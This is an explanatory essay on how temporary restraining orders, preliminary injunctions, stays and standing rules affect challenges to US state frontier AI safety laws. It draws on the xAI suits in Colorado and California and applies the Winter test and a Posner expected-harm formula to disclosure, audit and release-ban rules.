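# How Preliminary Injunctions and Emergency Litigation Shape the Pace of Frontier AI Safety Rules

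## Emergency court orders and the AI rules they can block

A preliminary injunction is a court order, made after a hearing, that forbids or requires some conduct until a lawsuit ends. In the United States, a company that objects to a new law can ask a federal judge for one almost as soon as the law is enacted, and the judge can grant it long before any court decides whether the law is valid. These orders now matter to AI because states have begun to pass safety laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A few weeks of hurried litigation can determine whether such a law takes effect on schedule.

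A state AI law can be put on hold before its challenger has persuaded a judge of anything, as happened in Colorado in the spring of 2026. The state's law against discrimination by AI systems was due to take effect on 30 June. On 9 April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop it, and about two weeks later the US Justice Department joined on xAI's side, according to National Law Review (2026). On 27 April, eighteen days after xAI sued, a magistrate judge put enforcement on hold in response to a joint motion, to which the state's own attorney general, Phil Weiser, was a party (US District Court for the District of Colorado, *Minute Order*, 2026). The hold runs until two weeks after the court rules on a request for a preliminary injunction, which xAI had not yet filed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

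Colorado's law is about discrimination, so it isn't a safety rule in the usual sense of a binding government restriction on a frontier developer, justified as a way to prevent serious harm. A suit against a safety rule would go through the same stages.

### The stages of an emergency case

The case opens with a complaint, which states who is suing, on what legal grounds, and what they want the judge to order. If the company has standing (roughly, a concrete injury that the court could remedy), it can bring a pre-enforcement challenge, a suit filed before anyone has applied the rule to it, so it does not have to break the rule and wait for a fine. In federal court the defendant normally has 21 days to answer, or 60 if it is a federal agency, but the court can consider requests for emergency relief before the defendant answers.

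The fastest relief is a temporary restraining order (TRO), which freezes the situation until the judge can hold a full hearing. A judge can issue one within hours or days, in rare cases without hearing from the other side. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits a TRO granted without notice to 14 days, though the judge can extend it for another 14 days for good reason, or longer if the other side consents. A company whose deadline is months away usually skips the TRO and seeks a preliminary injunction.

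When a challenger asks for a preliminary injunction, both sides file written arguments and sworn statements, and the judge usually hears from the lawyers. A decision tends to come a few weeks or months after the request. The judge considers, among other things, whether the challenger will probably win the case and whether it would meanwhile suffer harm that no later judgment could repair. If the judge grants the injunction, it normally lasts for the rest of the case.

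xAI also sued over California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. AI Law Wiki's *xAI v. Bonta* dates the complaint to 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The company asked for a preliminary injunction on 16 January, arguing that the law would destroy its trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). Judge Jesus Bernal refused in early March, about seven weeks later. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him faulting the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The law stayed in force during those weeks because a request for an injunction does not suspend a law by itself. A company that wants to avoid even a day of compliance therefore has to sue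 early enough for a judge to rule before the start date, or else ask for a TRO.

The refusal also left open whether the law is constitutional. The court held only that xAI had not met the standard for emergency relief, a distinction that Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) rightly stresses. TROs, preliminary injunctions and stays (orders suspending a rule, an agency decision or another court's ruling while review continues) are all interim rulings, which decide only who prevails for now.

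The losing side can appeal a preliminary injunction ruling immediately, although federal courts normally make parties wait until the case ends. This exception generally does not cover TROs. An ordinary appeal takes several months and sometimes more than a year. While it is pending, the losing side can ask the appeals court, and then the Supreme Court, for a stay, which those courts can grant or deny within days or weeks. A rule can therefore be blocked, reinstated and blocked again within a few months while its legality remains undecided. In the California case, IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) lists an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, among the steps still ahead.

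Final judgment comes after the parties have exchanged evidence and the judge has ruled on the full record or held a trial. A contested case commonly takes a year or more to reach that stage, and a further appeal can follow. Many cases end earlier, which leaves any interim ruling as the only ruling. In the Colorado dispute, Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* suggested that the suit might prompt legislators to amend the law or postpone it again, and either step would leave the court with much less to decide.

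### Who asks the judge for what

In both xAI cases, a developer sued to block a rule and a state defended it. This is the most common picture of AI litigation, and it puts the burden on the company, because the rule applies unless the judge acts.

A government can also sue a developer and ask a judge to order the developer to withdraw a product, change it or pay a penalty. The burden is then on the government, because the developer can carry on as before unless the judge acts. Governments can often avoid this burden. Where a statute lets an agency issue a binding order on its own authority, the company has to go to court to block it. So the government's choice of legal instrument can decide, before any argument about safety, which side needs an emergency order.

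Outsiders, meaning people or bodies that are neither the regulated company nor the regulator, can also go to court. An advocacy group or an injured user might ask a judge to restrict a developer, and a trade association might ask a judge to strike down a rule its members dislike. The federal government acted as an outsider in Colorado, where it joined a company's suit against the state as an additional plaintiff. An executive order of 11 December 2025 had already created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Schmidt (2026) points out in *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* that the order invalidates no state law, so companies must keep complying until a court or a legislature says otherwise.

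Sources differ on how far the federal government has used this power. National Law Review calls the Colorado intervention the first federal move to invalidate a state AI law under the executive order. Yet in June an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), reported no indication that the White House had acted on its threat to take a state to court. The story may have counted only suits that the government starts itself. Either way, by mid-2026 the threat had led to much less litigation than seemed likely from the order, and states kept legislating.

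### Licences, injunctions and who waits

Lawsuits take time, and someone has to live with the existing situation until they end. That situation depends on how the law controls the product.

Under a licensing system, such as the one for new medicines in the United States, a product stays off the market until an authority approves it, even while the company challenges a refusal in court. Under what one might call an injunction model, a company can sell a product without permission, and a government that thinks it dangerous has to persuade a judge to stop the sale. The product stays on sale during the case unless the judge grants an interim order.

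The difference grows as developers replace their models more quickly. Suppose a developer replaces its leading model every six months and a lawsuit takes eighteen months to reach judgment. If the developer were refused a licence, it could miss three generations of product before learning that the refusal was unlawful. If the model were already on sale and the government sued to remove it, the government might win everything it asked for, but a year after most users had abandoned the model. Either side can therefore benefit from the delay even if its legal argument is weak.

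Interim rulings can suspend a rule more easily than they can get a company a licence. To suspend a rule, a judge need only forbid officials to enforce it. To get a company a licence, the judge would have to order an agency to approve something it has refused or not finished assessing, and courts usually prefer to send the matter back to the agency. A licensing requirement therefore withstands emergency litigation over a single product better than other rules do. It is more vulnerable to a challenge to the licensing law as a whole, because if a judge suspends the requirement, the product can go on sale immediately.

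Which arrangement is better depends on which mistake does more harm. Holding back a harmless model deprives users of it and costs the developer money, perhaps a great deal. Releasing a dangerous one may do damage that no later judgment can reverse, and if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can then copy), no court order can recall the copies. People who think catastrophic misuse is likely will want the release to wait, while those who think it unlikely will object that a licence requirement lets an agency keep a model off the market by acting slowly, even if its concerns are wrong.

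### The three state laws

Congress has not settled the matter, and the main American safety rules for frontier developers come from California, New York and Illinois. All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and they place the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The rules address the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as an attack with a biological weapon.

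California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, so it is the only one of these laws that has been in operation. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) describes its transparency requirements, critical safety incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. According to a summary by the law firm ZwillGen, incidents must be reported to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or 24 hours in some cases, and a large developer that fails to comply may face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

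New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new model. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November and announced an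 enforcement unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. Its penalties match New York's, and only the state attorney general can enforce them. It also requires a yearly independent audit, which neither of the other two states requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The engrossed bill, an earlier text than the one Pritzker signed, bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer or receiving payment that depends on the result, and requires the developer to publish the findings within 30 days (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Disclosure and whistleblower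 duties begin on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Anyone who wants to block the audit requirement in court therefore has more than a year to do so before it takes effect.

None of the three requires a licence. The closest provision is in the New York act, and the Illinois bill has a matching one. It forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact people, and the act does not provide for an official to judge whether the model is safe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. An earlier version of the RAISE Act included a prohibition on deployment. DLA Piper (2025) reported an amendment that would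 remove it, and the amended act contains none. Some commentators still think a disclosure law is the right place to begin. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for this approach because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

These laws leave models on sale, so an injunction against one would mostly affect what the state and the public learn. Large developers must send New York a summary of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, so the state would miss at most one summary during a nine-week suspension. But if an incident happened in those weeks, New York would also lose the 72-hour report just when it might be useful. Overlap between the states' laws reduces the loss. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, and a developer excused in New York would probably still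 have to report to California, though up to twelve days later. But if a judge suspended the Illinois audit, no other state's law would require one.

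## The legal tests for an early order, applied to AI safety rules

To block one of these laws before it takes effect, a developer must satisfy a test that the US Supreme Court set out in a 2008 case about naval sonar. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the Navy because the sonar it used to train crews to find submarines off southern California may injure whales and dolphins. A district judge allowed the training to continue under six restrictions. The Navy objected to two of them, and the Supreme Court lifted both.

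The Supreme Court held in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008) that a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of equities favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest. Irreparable harm is harm that a later judgment or payment could not undo. The balance of equities compares what each side would lose from a wrong interim ruling. Judges apply the same four factors to a temporary restraining order (TRO).

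The lower courts had required only a "possibility" of irreparable harm because the environmental group's legal case looked strong. Roberts called that too lenient. He then assumed that the group had shown likely harm and ruled against it anyway, because senior officers had stated under oath that the two restrictions would make the training unrealistic. The Court never decided whether the Navy had broken the law. Officials' predictions about security can therefore be enough to defeat a challenger with a good case at this stage.

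Courts use a separate test for stays, which the Supreme Court applied in *Nken v. Holder* (2009) to a Cameroonian man who wanted to remain in the United States while judges reviewed his removal order. The applicant must make a strong showing that he is likely to win and show that he will suffer irreparable injury without the stay, which the Court called the two most critical factors. If he does both, the judge considers the harm to the other side and the public interest, which merge into one factor when the government is the opponent. Justice Anthony Kennedy added that a strong showing on one of the two critical factors cannot excuse a weak showing on the other. He also complained that nobody had given the Court figures on how often people who won stays went on to win their cases.

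In AI litigation, a state that had lost before the district judge and wanted its law to apply during the appeal would usually have to meet this test.

### When the government asks for the order

A federal agency that asks a judge to restrain a company must also satisfy *Winter*. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and workers, can ask a district court for an injunction while it decides whether an employer has broken labour law. Some courts granted these requests if the Board's legal theory was "substantial and not frivolous". Mann explains in *Justices side with Starbucks in union organizing dispute* that eight justices rejected that standard in *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney* (2024) and held that the Board must satisfy all four *Winter* factors. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that the lower court should reconsider the case but thought Congress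 had meant the expert agency, rather than judges, to make the main decisions.

The Board has lost at least one case because of the change. In May 2026 the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for four states including Michigan and Ohio, threw out an injunction against a hospital because the Board had not shown irreparable harm, according to National Law Review's *The Starbucks Effect* (2026). An agency that sued to take an AI model off the market would likewise need evidence that the model will probably cause serious harm during the lawsuit. The agency's own expertise would not substitute for that evidence unless Congress had clearly written a lower standard into the statute.

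State courts can be more favorable to governments. In California, if a law specifically provides for injunctions and the government will probably win, judges presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. A state attorney general would often do better suing a developer there than in federal court.

### Courts that accept a weaker case

Some federal appeals courts relax the first *Winter* factor. The Ninth Circuit allows an injunction when the plaintiff raises only "serious questions" about the merits, provided that the balance of hardships tips sharply in the plaintiff's favor and the plaintiff satisfies the other factors. The court held in *Alliance for Wild Rockies v. Cottrell*, a timber sale dispute, that this test survived *Winter* (Fletcher, 2011), and it restated the test in March 2026 (Ninth Circuit, 2026). According to *Preliminary Injunctions* (2023), an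 article in the Houston Law Review, the Fourth Circuit dropped its lenient test after *Winter*, and judges within the Tenth Circuit have disagreed with one another.

California, New York and Illinois all lie in circuits that kept some flexible version of the preliminary injunction test, but two of those circuits limit it. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, does not apply its lenient version to government action taken in the public interest under a statute, which would include enforcement of the RAISE Act. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, still weighs the factors on a sliding scale, but since 2020 it has also required a strong showing on the merits. A developer with a middling case therefore has its best chance in California.

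### The developer's legal arguments

The merits look different for a disclosure rule, an audit rule like the one in Illinois, and a release ban, which prohibits offering a model until an official approves it or the developer shows that it is safe enough. None of the three states has a release ban, though a legislature could enact one.

A developer challenging a disclosure rule would probably argue first that the state is forcing it to speak. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it, and the outcome depends heavily on how strictly the judge examines the rule. The most lenient test, which most rules pass, comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court upheld an Ohio requirement that lawyers who advertised no-win, no-fee services mention that losing clients might still owe costs. Under *Zauderer*, the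 government may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and does not unduly burden the business.

Most other regulation of commercial speech faces a stricter test, set out in *Central Hudson* (1980). The government must show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Under strict scrutiny, which is harder still to satisfy, the government must prove that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most rules fail.

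The frontier laws require some plainly factual disclosures, such as the names and addresses in New York's disclosure statement. A safety framework is harder to classify because it contains the company's own judgments about how dangerous its product is. Two 2024 Ninth Circuit decisions help developers on this question. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court upheld an injunction against a California duty to assess and report whether online services exposed children to harmful material. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it ordered an injunction against a duty to report how social media companies defined and handled hate speech and other contested categories. The court applied strict scrutiny in both cases because it thought the state was demanding opinions on controversial subjects.

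In the children's case, the judges objected that California was using companies to censor lawful speech. The state can reasonably reply that this objection is much weaker against a duty to describe how a developer tests whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon. A developer could still argue that training a model to refuse dangerous questions also limits speech. Private reports to a state emergency office are easier to defend, since businesses have long had to report accidents, finances and much else to the government.

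An audit rule also requires a developer to publish someone else's conclusions. A developer that disagrees with its auditor can dispute that the findings are uncontroversial. A judge who accepted this argument could block publication but leave the audit in place, and the regulator might then lose little. A release ban raises the question of whether a model's code or weights count as speech at all. Courts first faced this question in disputes over exports of encryption software. If weights are speech, an order not to publish them looks like a prior restraint, which American courts almost never allow.

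The vagueness argument is that ordinary people cannot tell what the law forbids, or that officials can enforce it as they please. Courts tolerate more imprecision in business regulation with civil penalties than in criminal law or laws that restrict speech. The frontier laws are exact about computing power, revenue and casualties, but less exact about when a model "materially" contributes to a disaster. That imprecision weakens a duty to publish and follow a framework only if it makes the duty itself unclear, and the developer writes the framework. The earlier version of the RAISE Act, which prohibited deployment that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, would have been easier to attack as vague.

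A developer might also argue that a disclosure rule takes its trade secrets without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, but it found a taking only where the government had promised the company confidentiality and then disclosed its data. Under the same decision, this claim is a poor basis for an emergency order, because a court will not normally stop a taking if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. Companies do sometimes succeed, as in 1998, when the First Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction against a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette ingredients. The frontier AI laws are less vulnerable to this claim than the Massachusetts law because they let developers remove trade secrets from what they publish.

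The claim that a state law burdens interstate commerce became harder to win in 2023. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on the sale of pork from closely confined pigs. Farmers in other states would bear most of the cost, but the Court declined to treat such effects as a reason to strike a law down. A law that favours local businesses remains vulnerable, but the frontier laws treat developers alike wherever they are based. A state release ban would face the strongest version of this claim, because a company might have to withhold a model from the whole country to be sure of complying.

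Federal preemption means that federal law displaces a conflicting state law. It requires a federal statute, or an agency rule that a statute authorizes, so the December 2025 executive order cannot preempt state law by itself. If Congress passed a law overriding state AI rules, preemption could become the strongest claim against them, and a court could then suspend them without examining whether they were wise.

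A developer can also challenge a federal agency's rule by arguing that Congress never gave the agency the power to make it. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. They also require clear authorization for agency decisions of great economic and political importance. An agency that based a release ban on a general statute about consumer products or emergencies would probably struggle. This argument does not work against the California, New York and Illinois laws themselves, because legislatures enacted them, but a developer could make a similar one under state law against any regulations that officials write later.

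### Attacking the whole law at once

A developer can challenge one application of a law, or it can bring a facial challenge, arguing that the law is invalid in general. A Supreme Court ruling in July 2024 made facial challenges harder. Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media companies moderate what users post, and a trade association, NetChoice, sued to block both laws entirely. The lower courts disagreed about how the First Amendment applied. The Supreme Court set both judgments aside because neither lower court had analysed the full scope of the laws' applications, as the Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) explains.

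Under Justice Kagan's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a court must work out everything a law covers, decide which applications violate the First Amendment, and compare them with the rest. The law is facially invalid only if its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. For most claims outside the First Amendment the standard is harsher, and the challenger generally has to show that the law has no valid application. EPIC's *Far from a Punt*, from a privacy group that welcomed the ruling, calls the *Moody* test a "dizzying burden". The phrase is an exaggeration, but it fits the Fifth Circuit's 2025 decision to vacate an injunction against a Mississippi law on minors' use of online platforms because the district judge had not done the detailed factual analysis that *Moody* requires.

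A frontier AI law is easier to analyse than a social media law because it covers few companies and lists a handful of duties. The Texas and Florida laws might have reached payment services and private messages as well as news feeds. A developer can also simplify the analysis by challenging a single provision. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a month and a half after *Moody*, the Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction against the duty to write children's reports because that duty raised the same First Amendment problem for every covered company. A developer could make the same argument about safety frameworks. Challenging a whole act would be harder, because a court would also have to weigh its whistleblower protections and private incident reports against the provisions that raise First Amendment problems.

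### Harm that a later judgment cannot repair

A developer that wins the speech argument has usually shown irreparable harm as well. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), a case about public employees whose jobs depended on party loyalty, three justices wrote that losing First Amendment freedoms "for even minimal periods of time" is irreparable injury. Later courts have made this a general rule. They also tend to hold that the public has no interest in enforcing a law that is probably unconstitutional. The choice between *Zauderer* and strict scrutiny can therefore decide the injunction request almost by itself.

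Lichtman (2007) disputes the rule in *Irreparable Benefits*, arguing that money could make up for most lost speech. A campaigner barred from marching one Sunday, for example, might gladly accept the funds for ten marches the week after. He sees the difficulty as estimating the right sum. The criticism is persuasive for a large company that has had to publish a few pages about its testing procedures, but judges still apply the rule.

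A court can ordinarily compensate a company for compliance costs by awarding money at the end of a case, but the Eleventh Amendment generally prevents federal courts from ordering a state to pay damages. A developer that spends $20 million on an audit therefore cannot recover the money if the state's audit requirement turns out to be invalid. Many courts treat such unrecoverable costs as irreparable harm. Others ask whether the loss is large enough to matter, and $20 million would be 4 percent of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold but a trivial sum for the biggest laboratories. Disclosure of a real trade secret is a better example of permanent harm, but the company must identify the secret and explain why a rival would want it, and vague assertions failed in xAI's suit over training data.

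A release ban would cause the most obvious harm. A developer that cannot sell its model for six months while rivals sell similar ones may never win back the customers it loses, and no one could calculate the loss reliably.

Delay weakens all of these claims. Courts reason that a company facing a real emergency would not have waited, and judges have refused injunctions after delays of a few months. California's law had been in force for eleven months by early December 2026, and a developer that had published its framework throughout would struggle to argue that continued publication causes urgent harm. That publication also weakens a case against New York's disclosure rule, because the framework is already public. A company can also sue too early, since a judge might decide in 2026 that the harm from Illinois's 2028 audit requirement is still too remote.

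### Weighing a small chance of disaster

The remaining factors concern what the state and the public would lose from an injunction. A state can claim some harm automatically. In a 2012 order, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a state suffers irreparable injury whenever a court blocks a statute its elected representatives enacted. The state's more substantial claim is that someone will be hurt while the law is on hold.

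*Winter* helps the state here. The Ninth Circuit had called the Navy's fears about its training "speculative", and Roberts answered that this is almost always true when a plaintiff wants to change what a defendant does. He also thought it relevant that the Navy had trained with sonar for forty years, so the case did not involve a new activity with completely unknown effects. Frontier AI is much closer to such an activity, and the disclosure laws exist partly to make its effects known. Still, the admirals had decades of experience with submarines, and the Court gives military judgment special deference, so a state attorney general could not expect the same treatment.

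Judges rarely put numbers on any of this. A formula that Judge Richard Posner proposed in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986) shows what the numbers would do. A maker of surgical staplers had ended its contract with a distributor, and the distributor had won a preliminary injunction. Posner reasoned that a judge who must act on incomplete evidence should choose the course that minimizes the expected cost of a mistake. The judge should therefore grant the injunction if

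P × H(plaintiff) > (1 − P) × H(defendant)

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, H(plaintiff) is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and H(defendant) is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. Harm to the public is added to H(plaintiff) if it would come from refusing the order, and to H(defendant) if it would come from granting it. The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing the order, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting it.

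Suppose a developer has a 40 percent chance of defeating an audit rule, and complying would cost it $20 million that it could never recover. The formula compares 0.4 × $20 million, or $8 million, with 0.6 times the public harm from suspending the rule. It favours an injunction only if that public harm is less than about $13.3 million.

If suspending the rule adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $200 billion disaster, the expected harm is $20 million, the right side comes to $12 million, and the judge refuses the injunction. If the added chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is $2 million, the right side is $1.2 million, and the judge grants it. The table below keeps the $20 million cost and the $200 billion disaster fixed.

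| Added chance of the disaster | Expected public harm | Result if P = 0.4 | P at which the two sides balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.2 million | Granted | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $2 million | Granted | 9% |
| 1 in 15,000 | $13.3 million | Balanced | 40% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $20 million | Refused | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $200 million | Refused | 91% |

Nobody can reliably distinguish a 1-in-10,000 chance from a 1-in-100,000 chance of something that has never happened, yet that difference reverses the result. The relevant figure is the extra risk from suspending this rule during the lawsuit, which is smaller than the total risk from AI. If the yearly chance of a disaster were 1 percent, the rule prevented one disaster in fifty, and the injunction lasted six months, the added chance would be 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 in 10,000. A person could accept the 1 percent and still doubt that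 an audit prevents one disaster in fifty. A good defence of a safety rule would therefore need evidence that the rule works, which is harder to find than evidence that the models are dangerous.

If a release ban would cost the developer $500 million and the developer's chance of success is still 40 percent, the public harm from blocking the ban has to exceed about $333 million before the formula favours the state. For a $200 billion disaster, blocking the ban would have to raise the probability by about 1 in 600. However, a ban might prevent a much larger share of disasters than an audit would.

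Estimates of P are uncertain too. In *American Federation of Teachers v. Bessent*, a 2025 case about government access to personal data, a Fourth Circuit panel reasoned that a plaintiff who must win several independent issues is less likely to win overall than to win any one of them. A 70 percent chance on each of three issues gives a 34 percent chance overall. Ward and Smith's *A Recent Fourth Circuit Opinion Signals a Potential Shift* suggests that this approach could change how courts assess injunction requests. Judge Robert King dissented, objecting to it as a heightened standard. The multiplication favours a developer that has several alternative arguments and needs only one to succeed. Three independent claims with a 20 percent chance each give it a 49 percent chance of winning at least one.

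Lichtman thinks the formula leaves out half of the error, because a wrong ruling can also give one side a gain that no court will later undo. His version adds the plaintiff's undeserved benefit from an injunction to the right side and the defendant's undeserved benefit from a refusal to the left. If the audit injunction also let the developer win $10 million of business from rivals still paying for audits, the break-even public harm would fall from $13.3 million to $3.3 million.

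*Winter* does not adopt any version of the formula. Posner said it was "not offered as a new legal standard", only a compact statement of the familiar factors. Judge Luther Swygert noted in dissent that the majority never assigned a number to any of the variables, and he doubted that anyone could. The formula also permits trade-offs that *Winter* seems to forbid. Under the formula, a plaintiff with a 40 percent chance of winning can prevail if its potential losses are large enough. Under *Winter*, it must be likely to win, and if "likely" means better than even, the developer in the example loses at the outset, whatever the public harm. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who dissented in *Winter*, defended a sliding scale and did not think the majority had abolished it. The Ninth Circuit relied on that reading.

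The requirement that harm be likely is a problem for people who worry about rare catastrophes. If a state defends its law by pointing to a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $200 billion disaster, an expected loss of $20 million, a judge may weigh that risk along with everything else. But if an outside group or a federal agency asks a judge to stop a model's release because of the same risk, it will fail, because harm with a probability of 0.01 percent is not likely.

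### Who benefits from an order

Federal judges sometimes issued universal injunctions, which barred the government from enforcing a policy against anyone, including people who had not sued. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), a dispute over an executive order on birthright citizenship, six Supreme Court justices held that federal courts probably lack the authority to do this. According to Weil's *Supreme Court Ends Universal Injunctions* (2025), district courts can now grant nationwide relief only through a certified class action or where the named plaintiffs cannot get complete relief without it.

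Complete relief for a plaintiff can still help people outside the lawsuit. An analysis on SCOTUSblog gives the examples of an order to end a nuisance, which benefits all the neighbours, and an order to redraw an unlawful voting map. A safety rule is easier to divide. Illinois can excuse one developer from an audit and keep auditing the others, so an injunction for one company would normally leave the rule in force for its rivals. A class action probably would not change this, because a class must be too large for all its members to practically join the suit, and the few large frontier developers can easily sue together. Under *CASA*, each developer therefore has to decide whether to join a lawsuit, and one that stays out to protect its reputation must keep complying. *CASA* concerns the powers of federal courts, so a state judge may still be able to block a state law for everyone.

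For federal agency rules, Section 705 of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how agencies make rules and how courts review them, allows a court to postpone a rule's effective date to prevent irreparable injury while it reviews the rule. Judges apply the same four factors. Because the order acts on the rule itself, much as the stay in *Nken* acted on a removal order, some courts have postponed rules for the whole country. The Fifth Circuit held in 2024 that this relief need not be limited to the parties to the case. Government lawyers have argued that it should be, and the justices in *CASA* expressly declined to decide whether the act authorizes vacatur, a final judgment that sets a rule aside. Section 705 does not apply to state laws or to the President's own orders. If a single federal agency rule replaced the three state laws, one developer's lawsuit might be able to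 suspend it for every company.

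## Who is allowed to sue

A federal judge can apply these tests only if the plaintiff has standing. The Constitution limits federal courts to deciding "Cases" and "Controversies", which the Supreme Court reads to exclude anyone without a personal stake. The standard account of this rule is *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). An environmental group had challenged a regulation that excused federal agencies from checking whether projects they supported abroad would harm endangered species. Two of its members had visited the habitats of endangered species in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return some day. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that hoping to return, without concrete plans to do so, did not count as an injury.

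Under *Lujan*, the plaintiff must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury of its own. The defendant must be likely to have caused the injury, and a court order must be likely to remedy it. The Supreme Court has said that losing even one dollar is enough of an injury.

A developer that has to pay for the Illinois audit easily meets all three requirements, because the state imposes the cost and an injunction would remove it. A Chicago resident who thinks the audits are too weak would have to show that an AI disaster was about to harm them in particular, that the state's leniency would be a cause of that harm, and that a stricter audit would probably prevent it. Scalia wrote that "much more is needed" when the plaintiff complains about how the government regulates, or fails to regulate, someone else.

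A plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must clearly show standing at the start. A state that raises serious doubt about standing can therefore defeat an emergency request without defending its law.

### Suing before the state enforces a law

A company that sues before anyone has fined it must face a credible threat of enforcement, and it must intend to do something that the Constitution arguably protects and the law arguably forbids. The leading case, which SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* summarizes, began when Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, wanted to accuse Congressman Steve Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. He complained to Ohio's elections commission, and a panel found probable cause to think that the group had broken a state law against false statements in election campaigns. The group sued, and the Sixth Circuit held that it had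 come to court too early. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in 2014, because the group had already been through one complaint and planned to repeat its accusation.

The frontier AI laws have no such enforcement history, but courts usually assume that a state means to enforce a law it has just passed, and New York has announced a unit to enforce its own. The requirement of intent can be harder to meet. X Corp., Musk's social media company, challenged a Minnesota law against distributing deepfakes to influence an election. In December 2025 a federal judge held that X had no standing to argue that a federal statute protecting online platforms overrode the Minnesota law. According to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, X had offered no evidence that it ever spread deepfakes with the intent the law requires, as its lawyer admitted.

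A developer challenging a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models could have the same problem, since it would not want to swear that its next model might qualify. It could instead argue that the ban is vague enough to cover a model it considers safe. A disclosure rule does not create this problem, because complying injures a company that objects to publishing the information.

A state can sometimes end a suit by promising not to enforce the law. In its petition to the Supreme Court, Susan B. Anthony List (2013) reported that seven appeals courts presumed a credible threat of enforcement unless a law had fallen into disuse or prosecutors had firmly committed not to enforce it. In *California v. Texas* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who objected to the legal duty to buy health insurance had no standing to challenge it, because Congress had reduced the penalty to zero.

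An attorney general's promise at a press conference not to enforce a law does not bind the next attorney general, who might seek fines for conduct during the period of leniency. The Colorado agreement dealt with this risk. According to StateScoop, the attorney general had said that he did not intend to enforce the discrimination law until he had finished writing regulations under it. The judge's order in *X.AI LLC v. Weiser* (2026) then protected xAI from later penalties for anything that happened during the pause, and it covered any replacement law enacted in the same session.

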